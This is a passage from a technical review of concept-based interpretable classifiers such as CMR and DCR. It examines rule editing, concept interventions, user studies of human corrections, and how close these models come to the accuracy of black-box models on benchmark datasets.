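The prototype term explains why the learned rule changed. For a 1 and a 2, the merged rule has four irrelevant concepts and scores 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, while the added rule scores 1. Training therefore pushes the selector towards the added rule for this pair. The merged rule is then left with only one pair, 3 and 0, and the same term rewards it for describing that pair exactly. (The paper says that the added rule takes over 3 and 0, but it must mean 1 and 2.)

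In every run, the learned rules eventually matched the true ones, and the selector used the added rules for the right examples. But the experiment has no control run with 100 more passes and no added rules. Such a run could not have succeeded for the sum 9, because its ten pairs need ten rules and the limit was nine. The sum 3 has only four pairs, so the limit can't be why CMR merged two of them, and longer training alone might have separated them.

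### A decision tree's rules inside CMR

In a second experiment, Debot and colleagues took the added rules from a decision tree. They used CEBaB with one label and six of the 12 concepts. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction, so a path such as "food not bad, then ambience not bad" can go straight into the rulebook. They inserted only the paths that lead to a label of 1, and compared four models:

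- The decision tree was the least accurate.
- CMR with only the tree's rules was more accurate than the tree.
- CMR with 15 learnable rules and none from the tree was more accurate still.
- CMR with the tree's rules and 15 learnable rules did about as well as CMR with the learnable rules alone.

Given the same concept values, the selector can change the tree's prediction from 1 to 0, but not from 0 to 1. Any input follows exactly one path through the tree, so at most one of the rules inserted from it is true. If none is true, the label is 0 whichever rule the selector picks. If one is true, the selector can pick it and predict 1, or pick a false one and predict 0.

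So CMR probably beat the tree by rejecting some of the tree's false positives. It could do this because its selector received a vector computed from the whole review, while the tree received only six concepts. The two models also had different concept encoders, which may have contributed. In the main experiment on CEBaB, though, the encoders of both kinds of model were almost equally accurate, at about 93%.

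The fourth result shows that the tree's rules neither helped nor hurt. They came from the same training data, so they probably contained little that CMR couldn't learn by itself. A domain expert's rules might add more, especially where data is scarce.

### Can the selector avoid an edited rule?

An added rule allows the model to predict a label but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the selector can give the rule a probability of almost 0. In the addition experiment, the selector was likely to use the added rules because they were correct and fitted their examples perfectly. It is less likely to use an expert's rule that contradicts the training labels.

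Changing a concept's role in one rule may also have no effect, because the selector can pick a different rule. Suppose the rules for "apple" are "red and not square" and "red and on a table", and an engineer adds "not blue" to the first. If the encoder predicts "red", "blue" and "on a table", the selector can pick the second rule, and the model still predicts "apple". To rule out "apple" whenever the encoder predicts "blue", the engineer has to add "not blue" to every rule for "apple". A formal check will then confirm that the model meets this requirement.

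Removing a concept from the rules doesn't guarantee that predictions will ignore it. Debot and colleagues suggest that editing the roles of concepts in rules could remove biases and ensure counterfactual fairness, which requires that a prediction would stay the same if, for example, the person had a different sex or ethnicity. If "bald" is made irrelevant in every rule for "male", its predicted value no longer affects whether a rule is true. But the selector can still detect baldness in the photograph and pick a rule that evaluates to false for bald men.

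Engineers can also edit a trained model without retraining it. If the selector and encoder stay the same, removing a literal from a rule can't lower the label's probability, because it can only make the rule true in more cases. Adding a literal can't raise the probability, and reversing one can raise or lower it.

However, the selector was trained with the old rules. If an engineer replaced the merged rule for the sum 3 with "first is 3 and second is 0" and didn't retrain, the selector might still pick the new rule for a 1 and a 2, and the model would miss the sum. Adding a rule without retraining is even harder, because the selector computes one score per stored rule and hasn't learned when to choose the new one.

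The selector stops affecting the prediction for a label only if all the rules for that label are equivalent. An expert can ensure this by writing all the rules, but a single fixed conjunction then determines the label.

### Why correct concepts need not give a correct label

Koh and colleagues had already found that a bottleneck model's training method and architecture influence how much concept interventions help. Debot and colleagues measured the effect of interventions on MNIST-Addition by replacing all predicted concepts with the annotated ones. The last column is calculated from their figures.

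| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Net reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck with a neural label predictor | 97.41 | 100 | 100% |
| Concept Embedding Model | 92.44 | 94.68 | 30% |
| DCR | 90.70 | 94.11 | 37% |
| CMR | 97.25 | 100 | 100% |

DCR still got almost 6% of the sums wrong even with every digit correct. In this implementation, the network outputs the embeddings and the truth values separately, so a correction changes the truth values but not the rules. Suppose the images show a 4 and a 5, and the encoder mistakes the 4 for a 9. DCR may write the rule "first is 9 and second is 5" for the sum 14 and a false rule for the sum 9. Correcting the first digit makes the rule for 14 false, as it should, but the rule for 9 may remain false, and then no sum has a true rule.

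Correcting a concept can even make a correct prediction wrong. In DCR's original addition experiment, the only wrong rule was "first is 3 and second is 6" for the sum 8. If the second digit was really a 5, changing the concept from 6 to 5 would make this rule false, and the model would no longer predict 8, the right answer.

Concept Embedding Models have a similar problem. The network computes both of a concept's vectors from the same misread image, so the vector that a correction selects can still contain information about the wrong digit.

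CMR probably got a perfect score because its selector received only the concept predictions in this experiment. If the corrected values also reached the selector, it could pick the rule for the correct digits. On CelebA and CEBaB, a correction doesn't change the vector that the selector receives, so it would pick the same rule as before. For example, if it had picked the always-true rule for a negative review, correcting the food or service concepts wouldn't change the label. Debot and colleagues leave a more extensive study of concept interventions in CMR to future work.

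### Corrections that spread to other concepts

Correcting one concept in CMR does not change the others, but in Hierarchical CMR the correction can spread to the concept's children and from there to later concepts.

Suppose the driving model's encoder wrongly detects a pedestrian at a green light, and the car brakes. If a person corrects this one value, both rules for danger become false because they require a pedestrian. Both rules for braking then become false too, because there is no danger and the light is green. In CMR, the person would also have to correct "danger in front".

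Debot and colleagues corrected more and more concepts on four image datasets and measured concept accuracy. Accuracy rose far more for Hierarchical CMR than for a neural network that predicts each concept separately. Hierarchical CMR roughly matched or beat Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models and Causal Concept Graph Models, which also let corrections influence other concepts. Part of the rise is automatic because every corrected concept counts as accurate, so the researchers also measured the change in accuracy on the concepts they hadn't corrected.

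The order of the corrections affects which model does better. The main comparison followed the order in Hierarchical CMR's own graph, which probably favours that model. When the researchers corrected concepts in random order, Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models did better on the bird dataset. The paper is also inconsistent about the graph order. One passage starts with the concepts that have no children, and another starts with the sources, which have no parents. Only the second makes sense as a test of whether corrections spread, since a concept without children can't influence any other.

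People can also shape the graph during training. They can forbid one concept from being a parent of another, force a concept to be a source, or write complete rules. Debot and colleagues tested this on MNIST-Addition. They forced ten concepts to be sources and gave the model rules that define 18 other concepts in terms of those ten. With these rules, the model stayed accurate even when the training data contained few concept labels.

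The rules helped because when the model predicts the sources correctly, the concepts defined by the rules are correct too, and because a label for one of these concepts also trains the model to predict the sources. For example, if an expert defines danger as "pedestrian present", an image labelled only "danger" still helps train the encoder to detect pedestrians. But learning sources from such indirect labels can also produce reasoning shortcuts, so it's safer to label at least some of the sources directly.

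### What happens when people make the corrections

In all these experiments, a program replaced predictions with the annotated values. Real users don't know which predictions are wrong, and they can make mistakes too. Two research groups have studied how people correct concepts in bottleneck models with a fixed label predictor.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each. Seven adjusted concepts, 93 times in total, but only 14 adjustments changed the model's label. Participants who adjusted concepts were 78.6% accurate and the others were 78.0% accurate, a difference too small to be meaningful in a group this size.

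The same researchers had 104 lay people play blackjack with a model's advice. Of the 52 who could adjust concepts, 23 did so, again without a significant gain in accuracy. Across the two studies, adjustments often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's labels. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models mostly didn't depend on the concepts people chose to change. A readable rule might help because it shows which concepts can affect its result, but the researchers didn't test one.

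Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, ran two larger studies with 705 participants in total. One group classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and the other told two species of sparrow apart. The model used six concepts and a linear label predictor and was right on eight of the ten items each person saw.

| | Emails (%) | Sparrows (%) |
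|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the model | 76 | 73 |
| Accuracy with the model's label | 81 | 79 |
| Accuracy with the label and the concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Accuracy with the label and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |
| Share of wrongly predicted concepts that people changed | 22 | 33 |
| Share of correctly predicted concepts that people changed | 9 | 5 |

Letting people change the concepts made little difference compared with just showing them. About a third of the people who could change them never did. Excluding these people raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly above the 79% of people who saw only the label. The increase may be partly because more motivated people chose to interact, although Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding the same kind of participants made no such difference for the emails.

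People left at least two thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected. CMR reached its perfect score on MNIST-Addition with flawless corrections, so real users' corrections would probably help it less.

Neither group of researchers let participants edit rules, which is probably harder than correcting concepts. A wrong rule can affect every later input, not just one prediction as a wrong concept correction does. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to avoid overloading people, whereas CMR's rulebook for digit addition can contain 380 rules over 20 concepts. In the rule-editing experiment on that task, a program found the faulty rules, and the researchers already knew the right ones.

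## How close does accuracy come to black-box models?

Models that write a rule for each input are usually somewhat less accurate than black-box models, but the gap varies a lot between tests. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) found that DCR was 4.5 percentage points less accurate than a black-box network on everyday photographs, and also less accurate than a bottleneck model with a linear label predictor. It didn't test CMR. In its original 2024 evaluation, CMR scored 2 to 4 points below a black box on faces, reviews and birds, but on faces much of its accuracy came from information that its concepts don't contain.

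### DCR on everyday photographs

Steinmann and colleagues labelled photographs according to ten logical rules about the objects in them. "Double serving", for example, holds when a photograph shows exactly two of the three categories bottle, cup and pizza. The models trained on 25,000 photographs and then predicted which rules hold for 3,500 new ones.

The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on images that satisfy a rule and on images that don't, so guessing gives 50%. Steinmann and colleagues also report accuracy on near-boundary images, which narrowly fail a rule. For "double serving", these images show either one of the three categories or all three. The table gives some of their results in percent.

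| Model | Balanced accuracy | Images that satisfy the rule | Near-boundary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCR | 82.3 | 76.6 | 48.5 |
| Black box (ResNet-50, an image network) | 86.8 | 86.5 | 40.5 |
| Bottleneck, linear label predictor | 86.0 | 89.6 | 30.8 |
| Bottleneck, neural label predictor | 86.7 | 90.9 | 32.9 |
| Pretrained object detector, neural label predictor | 92.1 | 92.9 | 48.5 |
| True object labels, neural label predictor | 99.6 | 99.6 | 94.3 |

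DCR had the lowest balanced accuracy of the twelve models compared. Its results also varied the most, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points over five runs, compared with 0.4 for the black box.

DCR was more accurate than the black box on near-boundary images, but this doesn't mean that it learned the rules more precisely, because a model that answers "no" more often gets more of these images right and more of the positive images wrong. The average accuracy on the two kinds of images is almost the same, 62.6% for DCR and 63.5% for the black box.

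DCR did poorly at recognising images that satisfy a rule. Conjunctions are prone to this mistake because a single false literal makes them false. Steinmann and colleagues blame noisy perception and the large number of concepts. Noise probably doesn't explain all of it, since the bottleneck models also had to recognise the objects in the photographs and did better. Four of the ten rules, such as "more cars than trucks", also involve counting. A conjunction can express these only if there are concepts for particular numbers of objects.

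On this task, a neural label predictor that received its concepts from a pretrained object detector beat the black-box model by 5 points, so good concepts helped more than direct access to the pixels.

In a second test with only 24 training images per rule, DCR was 52.3% accurate, barely better than guessing, while the black box reached 62.3%. A neural label predictor given the true object labels reached only 62.8%, so learning from so few examples was hard even without perception problems. Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model given the examples in its prompt, reached 75.5%.

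Two other recent tests, described earlier, are less useful for comparing accuracy with black-box models. Vemuri and colleagues compared DCR only with their own fixed logic gates, and Debot and Marra focused on how much DCR and CMR rely on the choice of rule.

### DCR's original results

DCR looked much better in its first evaluation. In 2023, Barbiero and colleagues reported an AUC up to about 25% higher than that of readable models, with the largest gains on Dot and CelebA.

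In this comparison, however, DCR had both the concept embeddings and the truth values, while the readable models had only the truth values, which can't fully determine the label on Dot. Barbiero and colleagues also trained decision trees and logistic regression on the embeddings, and most of these models improved, although their predictions were no longer readable. At least part of DCR's lead therefore came from the embeddings.

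On MNIST-Addition, DCR got 97.4% of the sums right. Four systems that started with the rules of addition (DeepProbLog, DeepStochLog, Embed2Sym and Logic Tensor Networks) got between 97.2% and 98.0%. All five learned to read the digits with only the sums as labels, so having to learn the rules as well lowered DCR's accuracy by at most 0.6 points. This is a strong result, but it doesn't compare DCR with a black-box model, because none of the five is one.

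### Changing the concepts after training

The CelebA result comes from an unusual test in which Barbiero and colleagues changed the concepts between training and testing. They wanted to imitate having concepts that are related to the original ones but not identical, such as "beard" and "mustache". The models trained on the three most frequent attributes, and the test used the third, fourth and fifth most frequent.

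DCR can process the new concepts without any adjustment, but the other models need a fixed list of inputs, so Barbiero and colleagues filled the gaps with zeros. Presumably each attribute had its own place in the list:

| | 1st attribute | 2nd attribute | 3rd attribute | 4th attribute | 5th attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | value | value | value | 0 | 0 |
| Test | 0 | 0 | value | value | value |

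With this layout, logistic regression can't learn useful weights for the fourth and fifth attributes, because they are always 0 during training. In the test, the first two are no longer available, so it can use only the third. It isn't surprising that the readable models did little better than chance.

DCR also had an advantage in its inputs, since even the embeddings of the new attributes could contain information about the label. The change wouldn't have affected a black box that works directly on the photographs, because the photographs stay the same. The test shows that DCR can accept new concepts, but it doesn't measure how close DCR comes to black-box accuracy.

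### CMR's original results

In 2024, Debot and colleagues compared CMR with DCR, other concept-based models and a black-box model. All the concept-based models used hard concepts. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for CUB, where it shows AUC multiplied by 100.

| Model | CelebA | CEBaB | CUB | MNIST+ | MNIST+\* | C-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMR | 63.17 | 85.14 | 60.07 | 97.25 | 94.65 | 99.12 |
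| DCR | 35.65 | 67.30 | 50.00 | 90.70 | 92.24 | 98.99 |
| Concept Embedding Model | 65.44 | 83.30 | 57.03 | 92.44 | 92.94 | 99.32 |
| Bottleneck, linear | 49.02 | 45.15 | 50.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.07 |
| Bottleneck, neural network | 50.29 | 83.70 | 55.83 | 97.41 | 72.51 | 99.42 |
| Bottleneck, decision tree | 49.60 | 83.15 | 51.83 | 96.73 | 77.63 | 99.44 |
| Bottleneck, XGBoost | 50.39 | 83.80 | 62.97 | 96.73 | 76.54 | 99.44 |
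| Black box | 65.33 | 88.67 | 64.07 | 83.26 | 83.26 | 99.19 |

The accuracy figures are strict because a prediction counts as correct only if every label is right. On CelebA, the model must get black hair, wavy hair and sex all right. If mistakes on the three labels were independent and equally common, the black box's 65% accuracy would correspond to about 87% per label.

CMR's accuracy was 2.2 percentage points below the black box's on CelebA, 3.5 on CEBaB and 4.0 on CUB. On CEBaB, CMR misclassified 14.9% of the reviews and the black box misclassified 11.3%, so CMR made almost a third more mistakes.

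Each figure is the average of only three runs. Debot and colleagues call their margins of error standard errors, but they are more likely standard deviations. The margin for the linear predictor on CEBaB is 29.93, and three accuracies that average 45.15 cannot have a standard error that large.

CMR's accuracy advantage over the best bottleneck model depends on whether the concepts are complete. It was about 13 points on CelebA and 17 on MNIST+\*, the two datasets that Debot and colleagues call incomplete. On CEBaB it was 1.3 points, and on the other three datasets a bottleneck model did slightly better. On CUB, XGBoost beat CMR by 2.9 points using concepts predicted by CMR's encoder.

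### How strong were the black boxes?

On MNIST+, the black box got only 83.26% of the sums right, 14 points less than CMR. This is a weak reference for two reasons:

- The black box learned only from the sums, while the concept-based models also learned from labels for every digit.
- Its training seems to have been unstable, with a margin of 8.71 points over three runs. It passed the two image vectors through ten layers that combine them and then through ten hidden layers, and plain networks this deep can be hard to train.

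DCR originally reached about 97% on this task without digit labels, although it used a separate digit classifier for each image. CMR nearly matches the 97.41% reached by the bottleneck with a neural label predictor, which is a fairer comparison because both models had the same digit labels.

The black boxes on CelebA and CUB weren't especially strong either. They learned from vectors that a ResNet18, a fairly small image network, had computed from the photographs in advance. CMR comes close to the black box on CUB, but that black box performs poorly, with an AUC of 64 where guessing would score 50 and a perfect model 100. By contrast, the standard bottleneck model in Vemuri and colleagues' tests correctly identified 75.2% of the birds from all 200 species.

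The models had a stronger starting point on CEBaB. Debot and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT, a language model, jointly on the concepts and the review's label, and all the models then used its output. The vector that CMR's selector received therefore already contained information about whether the review was positive.

### Why did DCR do so badly?

DCR scored lower than a decision tree on five of the six datasets, and on CelebA it scored 13 points below even the linear predictor. Debot and colleagues don't explain these results, but their setup differed from the original in several ways.

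The first difference is in the task and the metric. The 2023 results on CelebA are AUC values for a different label with three concepts, while the 2024 test had 37 concepts and three labels. AUC depends only on how a model ranks examples, so it can be high even if all the scores are far too low. The stricter accuracy measure presumably requires every score to be on the correct side of 0.5. Suppose the correct sum of two digits scores 0.4 and all the others score 0.01. Picking the highest score gives the right answer, but the prediction is wrong under the stricter measure because no sum scores above 0.5.

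Debot and colleagues also used the product version of fuzzy logic, where the original DCR used the minimum version. With hard concepts, each literal equals the role value or 1 minus it. If all the role values are around 0.5 at the start of training and all the concepts are relevant, the minimum version gives every class a score of about 0.5. In the product version, the score is 0.5 multiplied by itself once per concept:

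| Dataset | Concepts | Starting score, product version | Average literal needed for a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 12 | 0.0002 | 0.944 |
| MNIST+ | 20 | 0.000001 | 0.966 |
| CelebA | 37 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | 0.981 |
| CUB | 112 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 0.994 |

The averages in the last column are geometric. DCR could avoid the problem by making most concepts irrelevant, but Debot and colleagues set the temperature to 10. At that temperature, with 37 concepts, the published relevance formula drops a concept only if its raw score is about 44 lower than all the others.

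Hard concepts make a long conjunction more likely to be false when it should be true. The role network isn't given the rounded truth value, so it has to predict from the embedding whether a concept at around 50% was rounded up or down. If the prediction is wrong, the literal is false. If the network predicted the rounded value correctly 97% of the time, independently for each concept, a rule that should be true would have no false literals in 69% of cases with 12 concepts, 32% with 37 and 3% with 112.

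The original DCR was trained for 3,000 passes on finished embeddings, while Debot and colleagues trained DCR together with its encoder, for 100 passes on CelebA and 300 on CEBaB.

On CUB, DCR scored exactly 50.00 in every run, which suggests that it always gave the same answer. Each of the ten species appears in only about 0.5% of the photographs, so a model that always answers "no" is right about 99.5% of the time. To correct for this imbalance, Debot and colleagues weighted negative examples by 0.005 in CMR and positive examples by 200 in XGBoost. They mention no such correction for DCR, and they multiplied its label error by 0.01. CMR and XGBoost were the two best concept-based models on this dataset.

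On MNIST+, DCR's errors came mainly from misreading digits. A misread digit usually makes two of an image's ten concepts wrong, the true digit and the one predicted instead. DCR's concept accuracy of 99.21% therefore implies that it misread about 4% of the digits and got both digits right in about 92% of pairs, which is close to its label accuracy of 90.70%. The same calculation for CMR gives 97.4%, and its label accuracy was 97.25%.

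None of this fully explains why DCR was 16 points less accurate than a decision tree on CEBaB. DCR predicted the concepts as well as CMR, at about 92.7%, and both started from a vector that contained information about the label. With only 12 concepts, the product version should also cause fewer problems than on MNIST+, where DCR still got 90.70%. De Santis and colleagues reached 87.2% on CEBaB with DCR's rule-writing networks and a larger language model, within 2 points of their own neural classifier. This suggests that the low score comes from the implementation rather than from writing a rule for each review. Finding the cause would require rerunning the 2024 comparison and changing the logic, temperature, rounding and training one at a time.

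### Accuracy with fewer concepts

Debot and colleagues also repeated the CelebA experiment with fewer and fewer concepts, from 37 down to one. The accuracy of CMR and the Concept Embedding Model stayed high throughout, while the models with a bottleneck became much less accurate.

This fits their proof that CMR can match any neural network whatever the concepts are. With few concepts, most of the information must come from the selector's image vector.

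The image vector probably contributes even with all 37 concepts. The four fixed label predictors are very different kinds of function, yet they all scored between 49.0% and 50.4%, so the predicted concepts probably limited their accuracy more than the form of the predictor did. If so, around 13 points of CMR's 63.17% must have come from something other than the concepts. The other 50 points could have come from the concepts, but the accuracy figures can't show whether CMR used them, since it scores about as well without most of them.

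On MNIST+\*, a fixed label predictor can reach at most 82% accuracy if all digits are equally common. There are no concepts for 0 and 1, so it can't tell these two digits apart. Neither digit appears in 64% of pairs, and a perfect predictor gets all of these right. For the other 36%, its best guess is right half the time, which adds 18 percentage points.

The bottleneck models stayed below this limit. The decision tree was the best of them, at 77.63%. CMR reached 94.65%, so at least 12 points of its accuracy came from the images through the selector. DCR and the Concept Embedding Model also exceeded the limit.

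Anyone considering CMR would therefore learn more from comparing it with a flexible fixed predictor, such as XGBoost, on the same hard concepts than with a black box. If CMR is much more accurate, as on CelebA, its choice of rule is probably supplying information that the concepts lack. If it's only slightly more accurate, as on CEBaB, the concepts may be nearly sufficient, although the selector's choice of rule could still largely determine the predictions.

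### The cost of more concepts and rules

The work of evaluating CMR's rulebook grows with the number of concepts times the number of rules, but in practice, processing the images seems to take longer. Debot and colleagues estimate the total computing time for a single run of each experiment as follows:

| Dataset | Concepts | Input | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | 12 | precomputed vectors | 0.1 |
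| CUB | 112 | precomputed vectors | 1.8 |
| CelebA | 37 | precomputed vectors | 3.7 |
| MNIST+ | 20 | images | 4.1 |
| C-MNIST | 12 | images | 4.4 |

The slowest and fastest experiments have the same small number of concepts. The times are only roughly comparable because CUB ran on a different computer and the datasets differ in size. All the experiments were small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

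Barbiero and colleagues measured DCR's computing time on the bird dataset with 10, 50, 100 and 150 concepts. The time increased linearly at first and then hardly changed, possibly because a graphics card can process many concept embeddings at once.

Hierarchical CMR needs more compute because its training compute grows with the square of the number of concepts. Debot and colleagues point out that this quadratic growth is only the worst case at test time, when the compute depends on the learned graph.

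Concept annotations are another requirement that black boxes don't have. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a black box is easier to set up when nobody needs an explanation, and that logistic regression or another readable model may be enough for simple tasks. They recommend DCR when people need to understand the predictions and existing readable models aren't accurate enough.
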